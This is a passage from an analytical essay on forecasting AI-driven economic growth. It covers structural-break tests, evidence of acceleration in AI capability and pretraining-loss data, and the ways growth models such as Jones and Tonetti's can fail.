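In the fully automated example, output depends heavily on when people notice the high returns. If they save 25 percent for ten years and then switch to 56 percent, output after 20 years is 4.9 times its starting level, compared with 12.6 times if they switch immediately and 1.9 times if they never switch. The late savers only need to believe that the returns they already see will last; they don't need to foresee automation.

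Higher expected growth can raise actual growth even if only some households respond to it. Suppose half the capital belongs to households that always save 25 percent and half to households that save 56 percent. Growth starts at about 8.4 percent. After 20 years the high savers own about 87 percent of the capital. This shift raises the economy's average saving rate, so growth reaches about 12 percent even though no household has changed its own saving rate.

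## Structural breaks and how soon they can be detected

A structural break is a lasting change in the parameters of the process that generates a data series. For example, if growth averages 2 percent a year until 2030 and 5 percent afterwards, average growth has a structural break in 2030. Forecasters who extend a trend can respond to objections by promising to revise the trend when it breaks, but how useful that is depends on how soon they can detect the break.

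Outliers and drift can look like breaks. If growth collapses for one year and then returns to its old average, that year is an outlier. If the average moves a little every year, as Lucas thought the parameters of forecasting models did, the series drifts and has no break date.

Whether a series has a structural break depends on the model fitted to it, because growth can accelerate without any change in the underlying parameters. In the growth example where a research budget buys 10 percent more machine research each year, growth rises from 0.5 to 3.3 percent within 20 years, although λ and β never change. An economist who fits a straight line to the logarithm of output would find a break, but one who fits the idea production function would not.

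### Tests for a break

The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test for a known date in 1960. The forecaster fits one model to all the data and adds up the squared errors, then fits the same model separately to the data before and after the date. Two separate fits never leave larger errors than one, so the test measures whether they reduce the errors by more than chance would:

F = (reduction in squared errors / extra parameters) ÷ (squared errors left / degrees of freedom)

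The degrees of freedom are the number of observations minus the number of parameters in the separate fits.

Suppose growth averaged 2 percent in the first half of a 40-year sample and 3 percent in the second, with a standard deviation of 2 points in each half. The squared errors sum to 162 around a single average and to 152 around separate averages for each half. The F statistic for a break is then (10 / 1) ÷ (152 / 38), or 2.5. Without any break, F would exceed 4.1 in 5 percent of samples, so 2.5 is not unusual. If growth had risen by 2 points instead, F would be 10, which would be strong evidence of a break.

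Forecasters seldom know the date of a break in advance. Richard Quandt, also in 1960, proposed running Chow's test at every possible date and keeping the largest F. The largest of many values is often high by chance, so the test needs stricter thresholds, which Donald Andrews worked out in 1993. For a single average, the 5 percent threshold is about 8.7 instead of 4.1. In the example, a rise of 1.5 points gives an F of 5.6, which is significant if the forecaster named the date in advance but not if the forecaster found it by searching.

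The Quandt–Andrews test also needs enough data on both sides of the break, so economists usually don't look for breaks in the first or last 15 percent of the sample. With 40 years of data, they cannot find a break in the last six years, the period forecasters most want to know about.

In 1998, Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method to several breaks. For each number of breaks, a computer finds the dates that minimize the sum of squared errors. The economist starts with no breaks and adds them one at a time until another break would reduce the errors no more than chance would. The economist must also set a minimum segment length, because enough short segments would fit any series perfectly.

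### Why shifts in the mean do the most damage

In the 1990s the econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry found that forecasts fail mainly after a shift in the mean of a series or in the slope of its trend. Changes in a model's other coefficients usually do much less harm.

Suppose a forecaster uses this model, in which growth averages 2 percent and half of each year's deviation carries over to the next:

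next year's growth = 2 + 0.5 × (this year's growth − 2)

If the mean rises from 2 to 5 percent, the model's forecasts average 3.5 percent, which is 1.5 points too low. If the mean stays at 2 percent but the carry-over rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the forecasts are too low after good years and too high after bad ones, and the errors average zero.

Models based on theory can have this problem too. Many describe an economy that returns to an equilibrium, and when the equilibrium moves, they keep forecasting a return to the old one. A growth model that assumes humans do the research would keep forecasting a return to long-run growth of λn/β after machines had taken over research. Clements and Hendry showed that a crude rule, such as forecasting that next year will be like this year, can forecast better after a break than a model that was correct before it. Estrella and Fuhrer's results fit this pattern,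 since a shift in averages led them to reject their simplest forward-looking model.

### How long a break in growth takes to show

If automated research raises average growth, forecasters have to distinguish the rise from ordinary good years. Suppose that annual growth varies around a known mean with a standard deviation of 2 points, independently from year to year. The average of n years then has a standard error of 2/√n. A rise of d points equals two standard errors, a common standard of evidence, when

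n = 16 / d²

| Rise in average growth (points) | Years until the rise equals two standard errors | Years for an 80 percent chance of detection | Output above the old 2 percent trend at the earlier date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | 129 | 37% |
| 1 | 16 | 32 | 17% |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 8% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 4% |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 8% |

The second column gives the time at which a forecaster has an even chance of detecting the rise. Detection is uncertain because random variation moves the measured average above or below the true one. An 80 percent chance takes about twice as long. Smaller rises also take output further above the old trend before they are detected, by 17 percent for a one-point rise compared with 8 percent for an eight-point rise.

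These detection times are optimistic. If the forecaster has to estimate the old mean from 50 years of data, a one-point rise takes about 24 years to detect instead of 16. If good and bad years come in clusters, with a correlation of 0.3 between one year and the next, detection takes about 30 years even if the old mean is known. Checking every year also causes false alarms. Over 16 years without a break, a forecaster who applies the two-standard-error rule each year has about a one-in-five chance of wrongly announcing a rise or a fall at least once.

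GDP data can quickly test only the extreme forecasts. Growth of 30 percent would be obvious in its first year. Confirming the median expert forecast of 2.5 percent, which is half a point above typical medium-run baselines, would take 64 years. Confirming an effect of 0.07 points, the size of Acemoglu's forecast, would take more than 3,000 years.

### Adapting after the break

Trend forecasters can adjust for a structural break without waiting for proof that it happened. They can estimate the trend on a short window of recent data, so that old observations drop out. They can also use an intercept correction, which adds the latest forecast error to the next forecast. The forecasters Lucas criticised were already doing much the same.

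Suppose average growth jumps from 2 to 10 percent. A forecast equal to the average of the last ten years rises to 6 percent after five years and 10 percent after ten. With an intercept correction, the forecast is right on average after one year, but it also carries that year's random variation into the next forecast. When there is no break, this raises the typical error from 2 points to 2.8. The correction improves forecasts only if the mean has moved by more than 2 points.

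Both methods are an easy safeguard for next year's budget, which a government can revise when the forecast changes. They help much less with a power station or a pension scheme, because they adjust the forecast only after growth has changed. If growth keeps accelerating, their forecasts stay too low. For example, if the growth rate rises by one percentage point every year, a forecast based on the average of the past ten years is always 5.5 points below the next year's rate.

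AI forecasters have run into this problem. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of that year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20, but she went higher because progress might have sped up. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that by early March she already considered this forecast much too conservative. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, compared with about five for the previous leader, released two and a half months earlier.

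### Breaks in AI progress data

Measures of AI progress can reveal a break far sooner than GDP can. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, first appeared in September 2024. Since then, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models, according to Epoch AI. The leading reasoning models scatter around their trend line with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. If the old trend line were known exactly, an extra 8 points a year would put a new model two standard deviations above it after three and a half months.

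Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves on four measures of AI capability. The curves include a straight line, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date. The paper fits each curve to the early data, measures how well it predicts the next six months, then adds one observation and repeats the process. For forecasters, this is a better test than fit to past data, because a flexible curve can fit the past well and still forecast badly.

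Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the capabilities index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. For these measures, fitting separate straight lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the data do not clearly show whether there was a break or a curved trend. The two imply very different futures, because progress would continue at its new rate after a break but would keep accelerating on a curved trend.

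The fourth measure, based on the coding benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions developers had not been training them for. The measure also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little for a good chance of detecting a break. The three measures that did accelerate cover mainly programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so progress may not have accelerated as much elsewhere.

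The date of the break is less certain than its existence. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that progress on the capabilities index sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, and that progress on METR's time horizons sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. April is five months before the first reasoning models, so either the estimate is imprecise or something else had already begun to speed up progress.

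#### METR's time horizons

The estimated doubling time of time horizons depends heavily on the period measured. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. A revised version of METR's test in early 2026 gave about four months for models released in 2024 and 2025. In a year, a five-hour horizon would grow to 17 hours with a doubling time of 210 days, 33 hours with 135 days and 40 hours with four months.

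Estimates of the doubling time are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, whereas a plausible systematic error in the human times changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR hired more skilled people to time the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

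The time-horizon scale can also make progress appear to accelerate. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A small improvement can therefore move a model's horizon quickly across this range, which appears on the chart as an acceleration. This could explain part of the speed-up when models were in that range, but not the rise from 5 to 12 hours between the two Claude models.

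Measurement has become harder as models have improved. METR has few very long tasks, and for many of them it had to guess how long a person would take. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which covers more than a year of progress at four months per doubling. One such score cannot show whether there was a recent break. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

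#### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The largest apparent break is in OpenAI's pretraining loss, which Pachocki published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens (words or parts of words) that actually came next, as Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). Lower values are better. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a later model that produced groundbreaking mathematics. These values correspond to typical probabilities of 37, 40 and 47 percent.

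*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain 2026, for METR) fits two connected lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models tested on the same sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A forecaster using a scaling law would instead expect the loss to fall more and more slowly when computing power grows at a steady exponential rate.

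The sevenfold figure depends on an unusually slow period before the break. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. Nearly all of the earlier decline came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Over the whole period, the loss fell from 0.99 to 0.76 in about four years, or roughly 0.06 a year. The decline since February 2026 has been less than three times as fast as that average.

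Mowshowitz also mentions possible measurement problems. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, which would hide some of the progress made before 2026 and exaggerate the break. The sample of code is also small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

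Ord objects to using code because recent models train on more of it. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tested a similar loss measure on 19 models whose weights are public, and got much the same results with code, web text and other data. This weakens the objection, although OpenAI's models could differ.

### Finding the cause

A break test estimates when a trend changed and by how much, but it doesn't identify the cause. In the idea production function, a new training method could raise δ for AI research, while automated research would raise R. Both would change the trend in AI progress in the same way, so identifying the cause requires other evidence.

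The evidence favours new training methods as the cause of the 2024 break. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise solving problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. The two models had about the same loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, so the improvement came after pretraining. At about the same time, developers also began to give models more computing power for each answer, and Epoch AI could not separate its effect from that of reinforcement learning. AI agents were still too weak in 2024 to do much of the research themselves.

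Anthropic's later speed-up, which METR put at about twofold, is harder to explain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, and reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research. METR also acknowledged that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

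The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), suggests an alternative to automated research as the explanation for Anthropic's faster progress: the company may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, but neither company's pace had doubled twice. If automated research were the cause, one would expect a second acceleration at OpenAI, which also uses AI agents heavily. OpenAI's pretraining loss may be evidence of that second acceleration, since reinforcement learning cannot directly explain a change in pretraining loss.

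Part of Anthropic's break may also be a one-time gain. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart with a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. This fits the data quite well. A jump raises the level of performance without raising its growth rate, so a forecaster who mistakes it for faster growth will expect too much from later models.

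Independent estimates of how much AI helps researchers can narrow down the cause of an apparent acceleration. On Anthropic's own index, the first Mythos model made about six months of progress in two. The spring 2026 essay *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates that AI had made researchers about 1.6 times as productive, which would speed up progress by a factor of only about 1.2 because research also needs computing power. That is too little to explain a threefold acceleration, so the essay considers chance or an unusually large training run more likely. METR's autumn conclusion requires AI to have sped up progress by a factor of roughly 1.5 or more, which is possible because the models had improved in the meantime.

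The break may matter for future automation even if AI contributed little to it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that some of the speed-up came from progress becoming easier, for instance through reinforcement learning. People who doubt that AI did much of the research should then conclude that each unit of research effort produces more progress than they had thought. If the easier progress lasts, future automated research would also be more productive.

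*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers an explanation for OpenAI's loss that needs no automated research. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once, using computing power it already had. One of the company's leaders had similarly described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition. gw doesn't claim that this explanation is definitely right, but it accounts well for both the long flat stretch and the sudden fall.

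If OpenAI's backlog and spare computing power explain the decline, it should slow once they are used up, whereas a decline caused by automated research could continue or accelerate. Pachocki thinks AI could contribute to a burst of pretraining advances as soon as 2027, which suggests he does not regard the 2026 decline as that burst. Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on December 4, is a further check, because a backlog at OpenAI would not produce a break at Anthropic.

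## How a structural model of AI-driven growth can be wrong

A forecaster who gives up on a broken trend still has to choose a model for the new regime. A structural model can fail there even if it fits the history of human research well. Parameters that the modeller treats as fixed may change, an equation may have the wrong shape for changes larger than those in the past, or the model may leave out a mechanism that used to be unimportant.

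### Deep parameters that change

Most of the evidence comes from dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which central banks use to forecast and to compare policies. These models derive the behaviour of the economy from the choices of households and firms that face random shocks. Their parameters are meant to be deep, meaning that they stay the same when policy changes.

In *How Structural Are Structural Parameters?* (2008), Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez tested whether structural parameters stay fixed, using 184 quarters of US data. They let the parameters drift and assumed that households and firms knew this and acted on it. They found, as earlier research had, that the Federal Reserve's response to inflation had changed. The parameters for how often firms adjust their prices, which the standard model treats as fixed, had also changed. Prices were more flexible when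 inflation was high, as critics of that assumption would expect.

These estimates are imprecise because the sample is short. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez also held the typical size of shocks constant, so some of the apparent drift may be a change in volatility. Lubik and Surico found a similar problem in the standard break tests.

A parameter can also appear to drift because the model is wrong about something else. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez imagine an economy of young workers who save and old people who live off their savings. An economist models this economy as a single household that lives forever and estimates how patient that household is. When the mix of ages changes, the estimate changes too, although nobody has become more or less patient.

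In *Labor-Market Heterogeneity, Aggregation, and the Policy-(In)variance of DSGE Model Parameters*, Chang, Kim and Schorfheide ran a larger experiment of this kind. They simulated an economy of many different households under several tax and spending policies, then fitted a model with one representative household to the simulated data. The estimates of preferences and technology shifted with the policy. The model's policy predictions also had large errors relative to the model's own uncertainty range, so a forecaster who relied on that range would have been overconfident.

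Growth models similarly average over differences. Suppose that computing and medicine each contribute half of technological progress, and that λ/β is 0.5 in computing and 0.1 in medicine. If research input grows 4 percent a year in both, technology grows 2 percent a year in computing, 0.4 percent in medicine, and 1.2 percent overall. An economist who sees only the totals would estimate λ/β at 0.3.

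Now AI raises the growth of research input to 20 percent, but only in computing. Average growth of research input becomes 12 percent, so the economist forecasts long-run technological growth of 3.6 percent, but true growth is 5.2 percent. If the extra research goes into medicine instead, the forecast is the same, but true growth is only 2 percent. The economist would conclude that λ/β had changed, although it is the same in both fields as it was before AI.

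Defenders of structural models can reply that approximate invariance may be good enough. Cogley and Yagihashi (2011), in *Are DSGE Approximating Models Invariant to Shifts in Policy?*, accept that strict invariance is unattainable, because it requires a correctly specified model and every DSGE model is an approximation. In their example, a model with the wrong Phillips curve is still a useful guide to policy for a central bank. But Yagihashi (2011) found that parameters shifted a great deal when the model misrepresented how credit affects the economy. Economists therefore have to check for each use whether the approximation is close enough.

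#### Would AI change the parameters of research?

Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez doubt that even ordinary production functions are invariant. When one input becomes cheap, inventors have a reason to develop technologies that use more of it, which can change how strongly output depends on capital. In the earlier example with machine researchers at a constant price, increasing capital's exponent α from one third to one half would raise long-run growth of output per person from 1 to 2 percent a year.

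*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) makes the same objection to the idea production function. AI could help scientists find earlier work and combine it in new ways, which would lower β. It could also help them choose better experiments, which Coey treats as a higher λ. Coey acknowledges that his evidence is anecdotal so far.

Coey's target is the growth model of Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, where machines gradually take over tasks in both production and research. Its long-run behaviour depends on a number Φ (phi), the percentage by which output per person eventually rises when research spending rises by 1 percent. As in the earlier growth examples, the economy spends a fixed share of output on research. If Φ is below 1, growth settles at

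long-run growth of output per person = Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. If Φ is above 1, growth accelerates without limit.

In the March 2026 draft, λ is 1, β is 3, and population grows at 1 percent a year. If automation continues at its historical pace, Φ is 0.95 and growth eventually reaches 19 percent. Φ is proportional to λ/β, so lowering β by 5 percent, to 2.85, would raise Φ to 1, and growth would no longer settle at any finite rate. Raising β by 5 percent would cut long-run growth to 9.5 percent. Nobody can measure β to within 5 percent, even for human researchers.

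The same uncertainty hardly matters for forecasts of the next few decades. If the stock of ideas is growing at 1 percent a year and β falls by 5 percent without affecting today's growth, the stock would be growing at about 1.02 percent a year fifteen years later, instead of 1 percent. A forecaster can therefore use the model for 2040 without knowing β exactly, as long as AI does not change β by much more than 5 percent, though the changes Coey suggests could easily be larger.

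The parameters could also move in the other direction. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that λ/β is about 0.32 for the US economy. In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), the Foundation for American Innovation expects this number to fall towards zero as AI researchers multiply, unless there is a major technological breakthrough. This is also speculation, but it shows that letting the parameters vary does not necessarily imply faster growth.

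### Equations that agree only on past data

Two equations can fit the same history and still give very different forecasts. Suppose an economy combines a fixed amount of labour, set at 1, with an automated input X that has a weight of 0.3:

Y = (0.3 · X^((σ − 1)/σ) + 0.7)^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two inputs. When σ = 1, the equation becomes Y = X^0.3. Output starts at 1 in every case, and the table shows how it grows as the automated input increases.

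| Elasticity | Input doubles | Input × 10 | Input × 1,000 | Input without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 0.8 | 1.22 | 1.76 | 3.10 | 4.16 |
| 1 | 1.23 | 2.00 | 7.94 | No limit |

If past data cover only one doubling, elasticities of 0.8 and 1 imply outputs that differ by about 1 percent, a gap that measurement error could easily hide. After a thousandfold increase, one forecast is more than twice the other. Increases of this size are realistic for computing. The blog Conversable Economist (2026) quotes Jones's estimate that a computer on someone's desk today is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s.

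Economists can estimate the elasticity better by looking at incomes as well as output. In the example, the automated input earns 30 percent of income at the start. After one doubling it earns 18 percent if the elasticity is 0.5, 26 percent if it is 0.8, and still 30 percent if it is 1. These differences are much easier to see than the differences in output, and they appear long before the thousandfold increase.

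Income shares can also be misleading. Capital's share of US income was 35 percent in 1950 and 33 percent in both 1975 and 2000, although machines improved enormously. An economist who fitted the equation above to these data would conclude that the elasticity was close to 1. Jones and Tonetti explain the same stability with an elasticity of 0.3. In their account, better machines lower capital's share, as happened with computers, while automating new tasks raises it again.

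This explanation requires an estimate of how fast tasks were automated. Jones and Tonetti got one by asking ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how much of each task machines were doing at different dates. They call this measurement "heroic". From it, they calculate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT judged, that minimum drops to 0.1 points.

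The elasticity also affects estimates of how much automation contributed to past growth. Jones and Tonetti ask how much productivity growth the United States would have lost if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no further tasks. With an elasticity of 0.3, the answer is at least 87 percent. It is 57 percent with an elasticity of 0.1 and 134 percent with 0.5, which means productivity would have fallen. Automation accounts for most of the growth in all three cases, so that finding is fairly robust, but the exact share is not.

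Past data contain even less information about the last tasks machines will take over. Jones and Tonetti fit a curve for how well machines do each task relative to people, using four dates between 1950 and 2023. They then try three scenarios for what happens in the end: machines are never able to do 3 percent of tasks, the share left to people shrinks towards zero without reaching it, or machines take over every task by some date.

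If automation continues at its historical pace, the three endings produce almost identical growth for the next 75 years. After that, growth explodes if machines take over every task, and falls towards 0.5 percent if some tasks always need people. Jones and Tonetti assume that people get better at their work at this 0.5 percent rate, which they chose by introspection.

A growth trend also has a functional form. The Foundation for American Innovation cites the economist Thomas Philippon, who argues that productivity grows by roughly constant amounts instead of constant percentages. Suppose productivity is 100 and rising by 1 a year. A forecaster who treats this as 1 percent growth expects it to reach 164 after 50 years, while one who treats it as a constant addition expects 150. After a century, the forecasts are 270 and 200, though nothing about research differs between them.

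Economists can disagree about functional form for decades. They have long tried to estimate how much education and skills contribute to the income gap between rich and poor countries. In a summary quoted by the Foundation for American Innovation, the economist David Deming says that two careful attempts together put the contribution somewhere between 0 and 100 percent, depending on the assumed production function. Forecasters of AI-driven growth cannot expect to settle on a production function from the data, but they can at least run their models with several and report which conclusions hold in all of them.

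### Missing mechanisms and the gaps between forecasts

The forecasts by Acemoglu, by Jones and Tonetti, and by Korinek and Suh all come from models that treat the economy as a set of tasks, some of which machines take over. Their results range from almost no effect to growth of 18 percent a year, mainly because the models include different mechanisms and assume different amounts of automation.

Acemoglu's formula implies that productivity would rise by 0.7 percent over ten years, or 0.07 points a year, if AI cut costs by 14 percent on 5 percent of the economy. His forecast is about this size. The formula treats AI as a cheaper way to do a limited set of tasks and leaves out any feedback from better technology to more research. Aghion and Bunel's higher forecast also leaves out this feedback.

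Jones and Tonetti include this feedback in their model, where it also speeds up automation. They fit the model to US data from 1950 to 2023 and run it under two assumptions about how fast machines improve. The slower one continues the pattern of US private business as a whole. Under the faster one, every machine improves as quickly as machines in the computer industry have.

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) gives the latest figures for the two cases. In the slower case, annual growth takes more than half a century to rise from 2 to 3 percent. In the faster case, it starts at 4.7 percent and reaches 13 percent by 2040. Both cases use the same elasticity and idea production function, so the gap comes from how fast machines improve and therefore replace people. In the March draft, machines improve relative to people by 3.6 percent a year in the slower case and 9.5 percent in the faster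 one.

Korinek and Suh's 18 percent comes from a scenario in which AI takes over every task. Scarce human labour then no longer limits growth, which depends instead on how fast the economy can build machines, as in the earlier example of full automation.

One of Jones and Tonetti's formulas helps to separate the effect of the elasticity from the effect of how much AI automates. Suppose machines become unlimitedly productive at tasks that now account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

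(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

The table converts this into percentage points of extra growth a year, assuming that the change takes ten years.

| Tasks automated within ten years | Elasticity 0.2 | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.2 |
| All cognitive work (33% of GDP) | 1.0 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| Everything except 5% of GDP | 7.8 | 13.7 | 34.9 |

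With an elasticity of 0.3, perfect software adds about as much to output as Acemoglu forecasts for AI as a whole. Automating all cognitive work adds 19 percent, about 20 times as much, even though the remaining tasks are weak links that still limit output. Conversable Economist reports the same 19 percent from Jones's journal article. Acemoglu's forecast is therefore low because he expects AI to do much less within ten years, not because of weak links.

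Weak links explain more of the gap between Jones and Tonetti's forecast and those that predict explosive growth. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.2, even unlimited productivity in 95 percent of the economy only roughly doubles output. This limit disappears if machines take over the last 5 percent as well. Jones therefore argues that growth can speed up substantially only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

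Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts much of this model but expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. It reports that a later draft uses an elasticity of 0.2, which makes weak links more restrictive than in March. It still treats the elasticity as a side issue, because it expects general-purpose robots to match a typical human worker around 2030, when human labour will no longer be the weak link. It attributes nearly all of the disagreement about growth to the disagreement about robots.

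The table partly supports him. At an elasticity of 0.2, extending automation from cognitive work to 95 percent of the economy raises extra growth nearly eightfold. If only cognitive work is automated, raising the elasticity from 0.2 to 0.5 increases extra growth about fourfold. But the elasticity would still matter after robots had replaced people if, for instance, energy became the scarce input, and the blog predicts limits of this kind after 2030. Its forecast for robots also depends on a debatable extension of METR's trend from software tasks to physical ones.

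#### Mechanisms that the models leave out

Coey lists several mechanisms that Jones and Tonetti's model lacks. In the model, every new idea improves machines at all tasks in the same proportions, whereas real firms have strong incentives to work on whatever task is holding them back. The model also has only one kind of idea, so AI research cannot speed itself up separately from progress in everything else. Coey would add a stock of digital workers that grows with investment in AI, and let people and machines work on the same task together instead of one replacing the other.

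Some of these omissions are more serious than others. Inventors were already looking for ways around bottlenecks between 1950 and 2023, so the parameters that Jones and Tonetti fitted to that period include the average effect of their efforts. Leaving these efforts out of the model would make it wrong only if AI made it much easier to direct research at bottlenecks. But AI systems that improve AI systems barely existed in that period, so past data contain almost no evidence of their effect. This second kind of omission is more serious because fitting the model more closely to past data doesn't correct it.

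Other models already include some of what Coey asks for. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek model several research feedback loops together, and *GATE* has separate equations for computing power, algorithms and automation. The literature review in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) mentions another recent model, by other authors, in which innovations form a network and explosive growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Adding mechanisms also adds parameters that nobody has measured, so a more complete model may not forecast better.

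Some mechanisms missing from the model would slow growth. When machines do every task in Jones and Tonetti's model, output depends only on the number and quality of the machines. Land, minerals and energy matter only to the extent that the modeller has counted them as capital. Conversable Economist notes that AI will not create more land or natural resources, and that organisations and governments may take a long time to adapt.

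### What modellers concede

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that standard growth models generally predict explosive growth, which they define as more than 30 percent a year, if AI can replace people in most or all tasks. Yet they put the odds of widespread automation followed by such growth before 2100 at only about even, partly because the forecast requires "extrapolating economic models beyond their empirically validated domains".

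This is a substantial concession because much of their argument rests on how many models agree. If the models share an idea production function that economists have tested only with human researchers, they can all be wrong for the same reason, and agreement that results from that function provides little more evidence than a single model would.

The Foundation for American Innovation dismisses the growth explosion as a product of knife-edge assumptions. In the simplest model, doubling all machines and AI workers exactly doubles output. If output falls even slightly short of doubling, diminishing returns set in and growth from accumulation alone fades out.

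Erdil and Besiroglu's main model is less fragile than this suggests, because investment also pays for new ideas. Growth accelerates without limit if capital's exponent and λ/β add up to more than 1. With λ/β at 0.32, capital's exponent only has to exceed 0.68, so land and other inputs that people cannot multiply could take almost a third of income without stopping the explosion. The Foundation knows this result, and its doubts about the 0.32 matter because if λ/β fell to 0.05, fixed inputs with a 10 percent share of income would be enough to prevent an explosion.

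*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) simulates many individual households to study taxes and ownership in an automated economy. Wossnig uses the model to rank policies under stated conditions, not to make point forecasts. In an earlier version, output grew explosively. This stopped when Wossnig replaced an improvised investment rule with one based on how much people save from wages and from capital income. Readers of the earlier version could have mistaken a side effect of the investment rule for a prediction about AI.

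Wossnig's model also assumes that owners of AI technology collect a fixed share of the economy's output, about an eighth, as rent, meaning income from control of the technology. He thinks this share is more likely to rise as AI becomes essential and the market more concentrated. If it rises with automation, it reaches about a quarter of output, or close to half in an extreme case. In a country that imports its AI, foreigners would then end up owning almost all of the capital stock instead of about 70 percent. Wossnig therefore describes his main results as a floor.

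### Finding and testing the assumptions

Defenders of structural models can admit all these failures and still argue that the models are better than a trend because their assumptions are explicit, so critics can find and test them. Coey could object to a fixed β because Jones and Tonetti had written it down. A forecaster who extends the 2 percent trend also assumes that the technology of research will stay the same and the number of researchers will not suddenly multiply, but neither assumption appears in the trend equation. Someone who learns that a company now has more AI systems than humans doing research would not know what to change in the equation.

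Erdil and Besiroglu's second growth model is a good example of an assumption that others can check. It leaves out technological progress altogether and asks whether growth could exceed 30 percent just because people build AI workers quickly. The answer depends on the cost of an AI worker and on the share of output that people save:

cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (saving rate)^(10/7)

The estimate that an AI worker costs $15,000 comes from 2023 hardware prices and a guess that matching a human brain takes 10^15 calculations a second. At that cost, the model's conclusion holds only if people save at least 20 percent of what they produce, which is normal for a Western country. If an AI worker costs $45,000, they have to save 43 percent. If matching a brain takes ten times as much computation as guessed, the cost is $150,000 and they would have to save everything they produce. A sceptic who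 disputes one of these numbers can therefore calculate how changing it affects the conclusion.

Explicit equations also make omissions easier to notice. Jones and Tonetti's formula for automating cognitive work holds the output of all other tasks constant, which means displaced workers contribute nothing elsewhere. If they took other jobs and raised the output of the remaining tasks by 10 percent, GDP would be another 10 percent higher. With an elasticity of 0.3, the total gain would be 31 percent instead of 19 percent.

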